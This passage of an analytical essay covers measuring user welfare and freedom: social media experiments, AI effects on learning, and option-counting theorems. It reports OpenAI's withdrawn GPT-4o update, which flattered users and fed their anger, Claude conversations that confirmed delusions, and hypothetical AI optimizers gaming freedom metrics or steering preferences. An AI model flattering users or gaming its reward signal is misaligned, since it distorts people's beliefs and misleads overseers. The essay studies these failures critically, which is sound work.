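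The researchers also built each participant a third feed from the ten tweets she most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and made readers happier, but it was less hostile almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed also contained fewer tweets from people the reader disagreed with. Asking users what they want may make feeds less angry but narrow the range of views they see, although a platform with more than 20 tweets to choose from might do better. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covers a single moment, so it can't show whether the effects last.

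*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) goes beyond what people say they want to see and examines what they do when given some control over their future behaviour. The 2020 experiment included roughly 2,000 American adults and six major platforms, according to The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution. In one part, the researchers offered people temporary rewards for using social media less. Use stayed lower after the rewards ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. In the other part, they let people set limits on their screen time in advance, and use fell substantially.

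The limits people set on their own use are the more telling result, because someone who scrolls exactly as much as she wants has no reason to restrict herself tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues also found signs that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so some of them probably misjudge how a visit will go. Using an economic model fitted to the experiment, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, though the exact figure depends on the model. By that estimate, about two-thirds of use has other causes, and much of it may be time people are glad to have spent.

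### Using a platform because everyone else does

People also use products they would rather be without for a reason unrelated to self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using real payments to give them a reason to answer honestly.

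They began with the usual question, which was how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her own account while everyone else stayed. Then they asked how much she would need if all the participating students at her university were deactivating theirs for money too. Finally they asked whether she would want payment for a deactivation that covered all of them, herself included, or would give up money to make it happen. They told students that they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university. The working paper gives these averages:

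| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment she needs if the others are leaving too | $40 | $36 |
| What she would pay for everyone to leave, herself included | $28 | $10 |
| Users who are worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |
| What a student without an account would pay for the others to leave | $67 | $39 |

By the standard measure, 93 per cent of TikTok users benefit from TikTok, but most of them lose when the measure includes what happens to people who don't use it. A later version of the paper by Bursztyn and colleagues put the losing shares at 60 and 46 per cent, according to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion. The main result also appears in the article they published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

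In a repeat of the experiment with navigation and map apps, students placed a large positive value on keeping them, which suggests that they weren't simply expressing disapproval of technology companies. Doubts about whether the mass deactivation would happen don't seem to explain the low valuations either. Students gave it about a 45 per cent chance on average for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform. But all the participants were college students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do.

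In capability terms, these students have lost an option. Let the first entry of b be 1 if a student uses TikTok, and the second be 1 if she is fully part of her classmates' social life. Before TikTok existed, her capability set contained (0, 1). Once her classmates have joined, it may contain only (1, 1) and (0, 0), because she can no longer stay off the app without missing out. She picks (1, 1), and the company gains a daily active user. The company can't tell from its usage data whether she joined to keep up with her classmates or because the videos are funny.

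This is option removal, even if nobody intended it. Each classmate who joined changed s, the social conditions in which the others choose. Companies can also remove options on purpose. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark text messages from people without iPhones, which some American teenagers dread, and suggest that such a feature could increase sales without improving the phone.

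How much students have lost is less certain. When the researchers asked why people stayed on a platform they would rather see disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out. That fear may be accurate, or students may overestimate how much their friends would exclude them, in which case (0, 1) is still available and they don't know it. Either way, a student who quits alone can't find out what life would be like if everybody quit. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls the situation a "product market trap".

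### Chatbots and the thumbs-up

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not report testing the ratings signal on its own.

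The checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company relied on the positive results and released it. The company had used thumbs ratings both to help train the model and as part of the evidence for approving it, so a fault that pleased users could pass both stages. Researchers had already produced the same over-optimization with simulated raters, and here it occurred in a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

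OpenAI fixed that fault within days because it was obvious. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for rarer and less visible problems in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They studied "situational disempowerment", in which a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. Since a transcript seldom shows what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion, ruled on whether a user's partner was a bad person, or wrote every message in a courtship.

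Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and their ratings of a test set usually matched human ones closely. They found severe potential for distorting someone's picture of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those on software development.

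The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were still above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message that no longer felt like their own, and come to regret it. Ratings can reflect only the harms that users have noticed by the time they rate.

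This evidence is limited because each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations are also not typical users. When the researchers used a reward model trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, the share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell much.

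The study also provides less evidence about capabilities than its title suggests. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, so a man who lets Claude write his love letters may count as disempowered even if he could write them himself. Their results are better evidence that approval is a poor proxy for what is good for users than that users have fewer options.

### What companies say they optimize

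In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It went further in August 2025 with *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

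In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a better target than minutes spent. A user who gets her answer in thirty seconds counts as a success if she comes back next week, so the metric doesn't reward wasting her time. But return visits can also rise because users have nobody else to ask or have lost the skill to manage without help.

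Advertising has made OpenAI's pledge not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT harder to keep. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in 2026, and in May it announced plans to extend the test to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A column on Advisor Perspectives (2026) described the pledge as the hardest of OpenAI's advertising pledges to maintain. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that commercial incentives could erode the early safeguards, as had happened at Facebook, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust and revenue*. These predictions don't show that OpenAI has broken the pledge. Outsiders have little way of checking, since they can't see which reward signals a company uses or how much weight each one has.

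### When continued use is good evidence

The best argument for usage metrics is that people can judge whether a product is useful to them, and they stop using it if it isn't. Someone who has used a chatbot every week for a year has had many chances to compare it with a search engine, a colleague or a rival chatbot, and she knows far more about her own needs than any researcher does. A company that ignored her behaviour in favour of its own theory of what was good for her would be paternalistic, and probably wrong quite often.

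Much of the evidence fits this argument. Students valued map apps even when the question covered everyone's use, and by Allcott and colleagues' estimate, most social media use does not come from self-control problems. But the argument depends on users being able to leave easily, which requires more than a cancel button. The user also has to be able to stop when she wants to, quit without losing touch with people or breaking an employer's rules, and notice when the product is serving her badly.

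Companies could test most of this with existing methods. To find out whether people can stop, they could let a random group of users set limits in advance, as Allcott and colleagues did, and see how far use falls. A cheaper method, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, is to ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with how much they do spend. In the worked case above, a user who wants five items and looks at nine has seen four unwanted ones. Setting p/(1 − p) equal to 4 gives a moreishness of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues advise against making the reduction of unwanted use a new target, because a platform could bring it down to zero by driving everyone away.

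Satisfaction surveys can help too. If users' satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop using. For products that people use together, a company could repeat the experiment done with TikTok and Instagram users, comparing the payment people would require to leave alone with the payment they would require to leave as a group. If people would require payment to leave alone but would pay to have everyone leave, themselves included, high usage doesn't show that the product makes them better off.

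A chatbot company could also test whether users stay because switching is difficult. It could give a random group of users a simple way to move their saved conversations and preferences to a competitor. If many more of them left than in a comparison group, some of the return visits the company had counted came from people who found it too much trouble to leave.

None of these tests would show whether a user's other options are good. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which people relied moderately or severely on Claude, and in roughly a quarter of them the person's other sources of support had collapsed. Friends and relatives were absent or estranged, or the user had rejected their help. Such a person could easily cancel her account. She may keep coming back because Claude helps her, but she would come back just as often if it were only slightly better than having nobody to talk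 to.

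## Better results with AI, weaker skills without it

A company or school can measure what people achieve with a product instead of how often they use it. For example, a school could count the mathematics problems its pupils solve. But if the pupils use an AI tool, the count reflects both their skill and the tool's output.

Assisted performance is how well someone does a task with the tool, and unassisted performance is how well she does it without it. In London and Heidari's notation, the tool is one of the resources in X, while her skill is part of c, her personal characteristics. A better tool can raise her assisted performance even if her skill stays the same or declines.

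### Experiments with pupils, programmers and doctors

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school. One group practised mathematics with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. Practice took up four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 and covered about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. All the pupils then took a test without AI. With the textbook group's results set to 100, the figures in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* work out as follows:

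| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

GPT Base left pupils worse at the mathematics than the textbook did, and GPT Tutor left them no better, despite a large gain in practice. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch". A school that judged the software by practice results would have preferred both chatbots to the textbook.

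Adults can lose out in the same way. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half the programmers, chosen at random, were given a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

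All 26 programmers with the chatbot finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. But the chatbot users averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for the others, according to Anthropic's summary. They were also not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without the chatbot ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical chatbot user. Shen and Tamkin think that resolving these errors without help taught the programmers in the first group more. The experiment lasted only about an hour, and its participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job.

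Pupils and programmers in these trials were learning something new, but tools might also weaken skills that people already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who inspect the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced software that helps to spot growths. The study looked at 1,443 patients whom doctors examined without the software in the three months before or after its introduction.

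The share of these examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the patients in the two periods were alike, a drop of 6 points would mean that doctors missed an adenoma in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000.

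AI may not have caused the drop, because this study was observational, not randomized. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but something else could have changed at the centres. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal about this kind of software.

### The Stanford review and newer trials

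By the end of June 2026, Stanford's AI Hub for Education had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues identified only 52 with strong evidence about cause and effect. They conclude that using AI to understand material is more likely to help students learn than using it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. Much of the evidence comes from universities rather than schools, and none of it shows whether gains last beyond the short term.

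The review includes clear cases of better work without better learning. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) gave some of 148 university students an AI tutor for mathematical proofs. Those students' homework improved, but their exam results did not. In a trial by Barcaui, Brazilian business students who used ChatGPT prepared a presentation in 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

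Unassisted performance has also risen in some trials. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision. Those with access to AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later.

Two studies outside the review are more discouraging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and gave up more often. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI tutor with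 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course's online system by 0.90. The tutor may have displaced other ways of studying.

The economist David Deming, who has become more optimistic about AI, counts 49 broadly positive studies out of 75, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative, in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026). The proportions were similar among the 14 studies that had verifiably registered their plans in advance, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the result. But the count ignores the size of each effect. Pooled estimates may not be more reliable, since Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that an audit of such research found serious flaws. Individual trials that test people without AI are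 the best guide for now, and they show that using AI can improve or worsen unassisted performance.

### Designs that protected learning

What seems to matter most is whether learners still do the thinking. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted most of the chatbot users by how they had worked:

| How they used the chatbot | Programmers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
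| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

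Those who asked for explanations or about concepts did about as well as the programmers without a chatbot, or better. Retyping the chatbot's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so the benefit probably came from mental effort rather than time spent on the task.

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may simply have asked more questions. The same problem affects Contractor and Reyes's finding that gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

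GPT Tutor avoided the harm from GPT Base by withholding answers, but withholding answers isn't always better. In a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those whose chatbot immediately gave the answer and an explanation later scored higher than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues point out that GPT Tutor used guidance from teachers, while the AI wrote the hints in the later trial. Whether hints help or just waste time may depend on how good they are.

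Rules about when pupils can move on may help too. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8. The tutor slowed their practice and did not improve their learning overall. It helped with one practised item, but only where pupils had to get three questions right in a row before continuing. In Spain, Rotter and colleagues used software to decide when students could consult a chatbot during reading tasks. These students did better on a later test than those with unrestricted access, but not significantly better than those with no chatbot.

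A trial in Sierra Leone found a clearer gain. Teachers of 1,423 pupils used Google's Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teachers set the objectives, had pupils work in pairs and led class discussions. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with standard lessons. Pupils who were already strong in the subject gained more, which suggests that existing skill is a conversion factor for AI.

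### Whether the tool counts as part of a person's capabilities

Someone who does better with AI and worse without it may not have lost anything. AI is one of the resources she can obtain, so what she can do with it belongs in her capability set, Q. Similarly, a short-sighted woman who reads with glasses has the capability to read, and testing her without them would not measure it. If AI lets someone write a program she couldn't have written alone, her Q has grown, and she can spend the hours she saves on something else.

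But resources can disappear. A supplier may withdraw a model or raise its price, or a school may forbid it. New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). A pupil who moves from Miami to New York may lose the tool, and she can't quickly make up for the years of practice she skipped. If she depends on a single supplier, that company also has a good deal of power over what she can do.

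Glasses are more secure than help from an AI system because their owner keeps them, many shops sell them, and she notices at once if they are the wrong strength. A mistake in an AI system's answer can be hard to notice once the relevant skill has faded. The programmers who used a chatbot fell furthest behind the others at finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check the chatbot's work.

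A simple calculation shows when each argument holds. Take two people with equal access to the tool, one who has kept her skill and one whose skill has faded. Let p be the share of occasions when the tool is available. Let A and A′ be their success rates with the tool, and U and U′ their success rates without it, with the faded skill marked by a prime. The average cost of the faded skill is

p(A − A′) + (1 − p)(U − U′)

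Suppose the skilled person succeeds 80 per cent of the time without the tool and the other person 50 per cent. The cost in percentage points is then:

| Tool available | Both do equally well with the tool | Skill adds 5 points even with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.3 | 5.25 |
| 80% of the time | 6 | 10 |

By the formula, a person loses nothing only if the tool is always available and works just as well once she has lost the skill. But the formula covers only one task, and she may need the same skill to learn something harder or may value using it for its own sake. On the other hand, she may gain more from the time she saved than she loses on the task.

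Conversion factors determine which case applies:

| Conversion factor | Little is lost if | Something is lost if |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | She can rely on the output or check it some other way | She needs the skill to spot mistakes or to learn other things |
| Social | Several suppliers offer the tool cheaply, and schools and employers allow it | One supplier controls access, or exams and jobs require work without it |
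| Environmental | Power, equipment and internet access are reliable | She often works where one of them is missing |

By these standards, the pupils who used GPT Base lost something, because later mathematics builds on earlier mathematics and they still had to take exams alone. It is less certain whether programmers do. The more reliable AI-written code becomes, the less often anyone will need to debug it. But Shen and Tamkin expect tools more autonomous than the chatbot in their study to weaken learning further, which would leave people less able to handle the errors that remain.

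In endoscopy, the capability that matters most is the patient's ability to live free of a preventable cancer. If her clinic always uses the AI software, she should care about how many adenomas doctors find with it. But at a clinic without it, a doctor who has come to rely on it elsewhere may be worse for her than one who never used it.

### Indicators that would reveal the difference

Results produced with AI don't show whether someone is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, observes that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one of them builds skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this difference is easy to miss on a large scale because records of AI use, which cover huge numbers of people, mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can show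 whether people are acquiring new skills, but they cover far fewer people.

The most direct indicator of skill is an unassisted test some time after people have used the tool. Somebody has to supervise the test, because people may use AI even when it is banned. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, about 35 per cent of participants who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Deming describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home midterm, despite a ban on AI, and 49 per cent on a supervised final exam. The exams were different and many students had dropped out in between, so AI use may not explain the whole gap.

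Schools may already have some of the necessary records. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) uses data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require work on an interactive graph. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, study time on the word problems fell by 26.9 per cent among college students and 31.3 per cent among high-school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. Walker and colleagues report that, on supervised tests, the odds of answering the word problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. The study was not randomized, but chatbot use plausibly explains why the two kinds of problem diverged.

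An unassisted test still wouldn't show how well someone can supervise the tool. To measure this, an examiner could give them a set of AI answers, some with deliberate mistakes, and count the mistakes they catch and the correct answers they wrongly reject. Comparing people with different levels of unassisted skill would help estimate A − A′, the advantage that skill gives even when the tool is available.

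Unassisted scores can also become a bad target. A school that wanted to raise them might ban AI, even for pupils who use it to understand their lessons or need it because of a disability. Publishing assisted and unassisted results side by side would make this option removal easier to spot, because pupils with little experience of working with AI would probably get worse assisted results.

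## Measuring freedom by counting options

Attendance, employment, usage and test scores all measure what people achieve. Economists have also tried to score sets of options directly, so that an evaluator could tell which of two people is freer without looking at what either chose. The simplest method is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that counting is the only method that satisfies three plausible assumptions, although they called it "naive".

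### The theorem and its proof

Let A and B be finite sets with at least one option each. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ∼ B that the two offer the same amount. Pattanaik and Xu assume that these comparisons are consistent, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. They add three axioms:

| Axiom | In symbols |
|---|---|
| All sets with one option are equally free | {x} ∼ {y} |
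| Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone | {x, y} ≻ {y}, if x and y differ |
| Adding the same new option to two sets keeps their order | A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, for any x in neither set |

If #A is the number of options in A, the theorem says that the axioms hold only for this ranking:

A ≽ B if and only if #A ≥ #B

An example with four ways of getting to work shows why. By the first axiom, {train} ∼ {car}. Adding a bicycle to both gives {train, bicycle} ∼ {car, bicycle}. The first axiom also gives {bicycle} ∼ {bus}, and adding a car to both gives {car, bicycle} ∼ {car, bus}. So {train, bicycle} ∼ {car, bus}. Swapping one option at a time like this shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

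The second axiom gives {train, bicycle} ≻ {train}. Adding a bus to both gives {train, bicycle, bus} ≻ {train, bus}, and the same step works for larger sets, so an extra option always adds freedom. If A has more options than B, some subset of A has as many options as B and therefore offers as much freedom as B. A offers more freedom than that subset, so it also offers more than B.

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) examines how much each axiom contributes. If the second axiom requires only that adding a second option not reduce freedom, the only possible ranking besides counting options treats all sets as equally free. If the third axiom is also weakened to cover only adding options, some rankings count options only up to a limit. Foster concludes that the first axiom matters most. A limit would stop an AI system from adding options indefinitely, but the system could still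 reach a limit of three with three useless options.

### Near-copies and bad options

In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) says that Pattanaik and Xu thought of their result as a sort of impossibility theorem and supplied a counterexample themselves. Under their axioms, if a person with only a train is as free as a person with only a blue car, giving each a red car must leave them equally free. But a choice between a train and a red car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. Pattanaik and Xu suggested dropping the third axiom because it ignores how similar the new option is to the old ones.

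Sen objected to the first axiom. Schokkaert recounts Sen's example of someone who wants to take a short walk home from the office. She is surely less free if she may only hop home on one leg than if she may only walk normally, but the axiom ranks the two cases as equally free. The theorem also implies that hopping, crawling and rolling home offer as much freedom as walking, cycling and taking the bus.

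A system that maximized the count would exploit both faults. It could divide an existing bus service into twenty ticket types instead of paying for a new route. AI objectives that count the states a person could reach raise a similar problem.

Many people count options when asked about freedom. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare insurance plans that covered different hospitals. When asked which plan gave more freedom of choice, 68 per cent of respondents answered as if they were using a rule based mainly on the number of hospitals, compared with 16 per cent when asked which plan was better overall.

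In one comparison, the first plan covered three mediocre hospitals and the second covered one that was better than all of them. Of the respondents, 68.5 per cent said the first plan gave more freedom, but 72.5 per cent thought the second was the better plan. When each plan covered a single hospital and one hospital was clearly better, 55 per cent said the two plans offered equal freedom, as the first axiom requires, and 42 per cent said the plan with the better hospital offered more. These judgments were about imaginary patients with at most three hospitals each, but they suggest that counting options can match what many people mean by "free" and still be a bad thing to maximize.

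### The best option and uncertain future tastes

One repair is to score a set of options by the one the person likes best. In the invented town, this rule would capture the loss to the 20 students and carers, because ending the allowances removes the option they prefer, but not the loss to the 60 workers, who still have their jobs. Sen recognized that removing every option except the best leaves the score unchanged. A system that maximized the score could therefore close all of a person's other options and spend the money saved on improving the favourite.

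Many people disagree with this rule even as a guide to what is better overall. Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases where a respondent thought that one plan gave more freedom but that its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. Respondents still preferred the plan with more freedom in 48 per cent of these cases.

Scores based on preferences can also change when only the preferences do. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. Judged by his new preferences, he is as free as before the ban. An AI system could exploit this by persuading people to want whatever is cheapest to provide.

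Some theorists would measure freedom using the preferences a person could reasonably hold instead of those she has, but they disagree about which ones are reasonable. Costella thinks actual preferences can still work if evaluators use them to judge whether an option helps a person express what she cares about, which she can do partly by rejecting it.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, offers a different reason to value options that a person may never choose. Suppose she picks a set now and an option from it later. She never prefers a set to a larger one that contains it, and she may prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Kreps showed that such choices can make sense as those of someone who is uncertain about her future tastes. A common way to write the value of a set is

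V(A) = Σ p(s) × (the value of the best option in A under taste s), summed over all possible tastes s

where p(s) is the probability that she will have taste s. An exact copy adds nothing to V, and neither does an option that would not be her favourite under any taste.

To calculate V, an evaluator needs to know which tastes she might develop, how likely each is and how much she would value each option under it. Her choices between sets do not reveal all of this. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models cannot separate beliefs from tastes. Doubling the weight on a taste and halving the value of every option under it leaves V unchanged. Sadowski solves this by observing how her choices between sets vary with external circumstances.

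Foster describes a more cautious rule that needs no probabilities. It ranks one set at least as high as another only if the first set's best option is at least as good as the second's under every possible taste. This leaves many pairs of sets unranked. If a person might have any taste, the rule can only rank a set above the smaller sets it contains. Foster also shows that a version by the economist Kenneth Arrow can reduce to counting if every ranking of the options is equally likely. Counting therefore makes most sense for an evaluator who knows nothing about what people want.

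### Diversity and overall freedom

In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) give each feature a weight and score a set by the total weight of the features that at least one member has. Their work began with species, but it applies to options too. A set containing whales and rhinoceroses counts the feature "mammal" only once. Similarly, if a set already contains a red car, adding a train raises the score more than adding a blue car, which contributes little except a colour.

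Choosing the weights is difficult because any group of options might share a feature that needs its own weight, and n options can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups. Ten options form 1,023 groups, and twenty form more than a million. Measuring how much each pair of options differs would be easier, but in *Diversity*, a later handbook chapter, Nehring and Puppe prove that these differences determine the diversity of a whole set only when the shared features fit certain patterns, such as a branching family tree.

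Van Hees shows how a simpler rule based on distances can contradict itself. Suppose a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set. Take holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, and start from two equally free sets, {1} and {4}:

- Add 3 to each. It is further from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. Then add 2, which is one week from the nearest option in both sets, so the order stays the same and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
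- Add 2 first instead. It is further from 4 than from 1, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. Then add 3, which is again equally close to both sets, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

The order of the additions reverses the result. Using the furthest option instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction.

Some diversity rules are consistent but easy to game. One proposal measures freedom by the distance between the two most different options. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, people allowed to express only the extreme opinions on a left–right scale have as much freedom of speech as people allowed to express the whole range. An AI system could suppress every moderate opinion without lowering the score.

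Diversity scores can also favour options that are very different from the existing ones but that nobody wants. Van Hees compares adding a red bus to a blue train, which is fairly similar, with adding a glass of red wine, which is not. A score based purely on difference would rise more with the wine, even for someone who needs to get to work. Nehring and Puppe's weights could prevent this if they reflected usefulness, but somebody would have to judge what is useful.

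The philosopher Ian Carter rejects a separate bonus for diversity. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that freedom has value in itself, beyond the value of the particular things it lets people do. He proposes to measure a person's overall freedom by the extent of physical action open to her in space and time. This requires much information about what she could physically do, but none about her preferences. Offering twenty types of ticket for the same bus service would not raise the score, since it allows no new movement. Opening a vast desert to people might raise it a lot, even if they wanted a better school instead.

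That would not refute Carter, who wants to measure how free people are rather than how good their options are. Van Hees likewise thinks preferences affect the value of freedom, not its amount. This distinction fits the survey answers about hospitals. It also means even an accurate measure of freedom could be a bad target on its own.

### One budget and four packages

Suppose a council has £6,000 to spend on courses for Nadia, a school leaver in a remote town, and can buy one of four packages. The diversity score gives 5 points for each subject and 1 for each time slot. All courses except computing run in the same slot.

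For the flexibility score, Nadia is equally likely to keep her present tastes or come to prefer practical work. Computing is worth 3 to her in either case. Nursing is worth 9 under her present tastes and 2 if they change, bookkeeping 7 and 2, and plumbing 2 and 8. Each of the other three courses is worth 1 either way.

| Package | Number of options | Best option now | Diversity | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
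| The same computing course in six time slots | **6** | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Nursing | 1 | **9** | 6 | 5.5 |
| Falconry, deep-sea diving and harpsichord repair | 3 | 1 | **16** | 1 |
| Bookkeeping and plumbing | 2 | 7 | 11 | **7.5** |

Counting options gives the highest score to six versions of one computing course, the best-option rule gives it to nursing, and the diversity rule gives it to three courses that Nadia has almost no use for. The diversity rule still scores the computing package nearly twice as high as nursing, so it reduces the credit for near-copies without removing it.

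Bookkeeping and plumbing win only on flexibility, and that result depends on the probabilities. If the chance that Nadia keeps her present tastes is above 75 per cent, nursing wins instead, so whoever estimates that chance can decide the outcome. An AI system optimizing for nursing could also make a high estimate come true by steering her away from practical work.

### Options that people cannot use or find

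All these scores assume that Nadia can take every course in the package. A course that no bus reaches is listed but isn't a real option for her. The same option can also appear on many people's lists. If a college advertises one plumbing place to 20 school leavers, that place is counted 20 times.

A list of options also doesn't show whether the person choosing is under pressure, which Foster treats as a separate aspect of freedom. A system that maximized a score based only on options could add new options and still push people towards a particular one.

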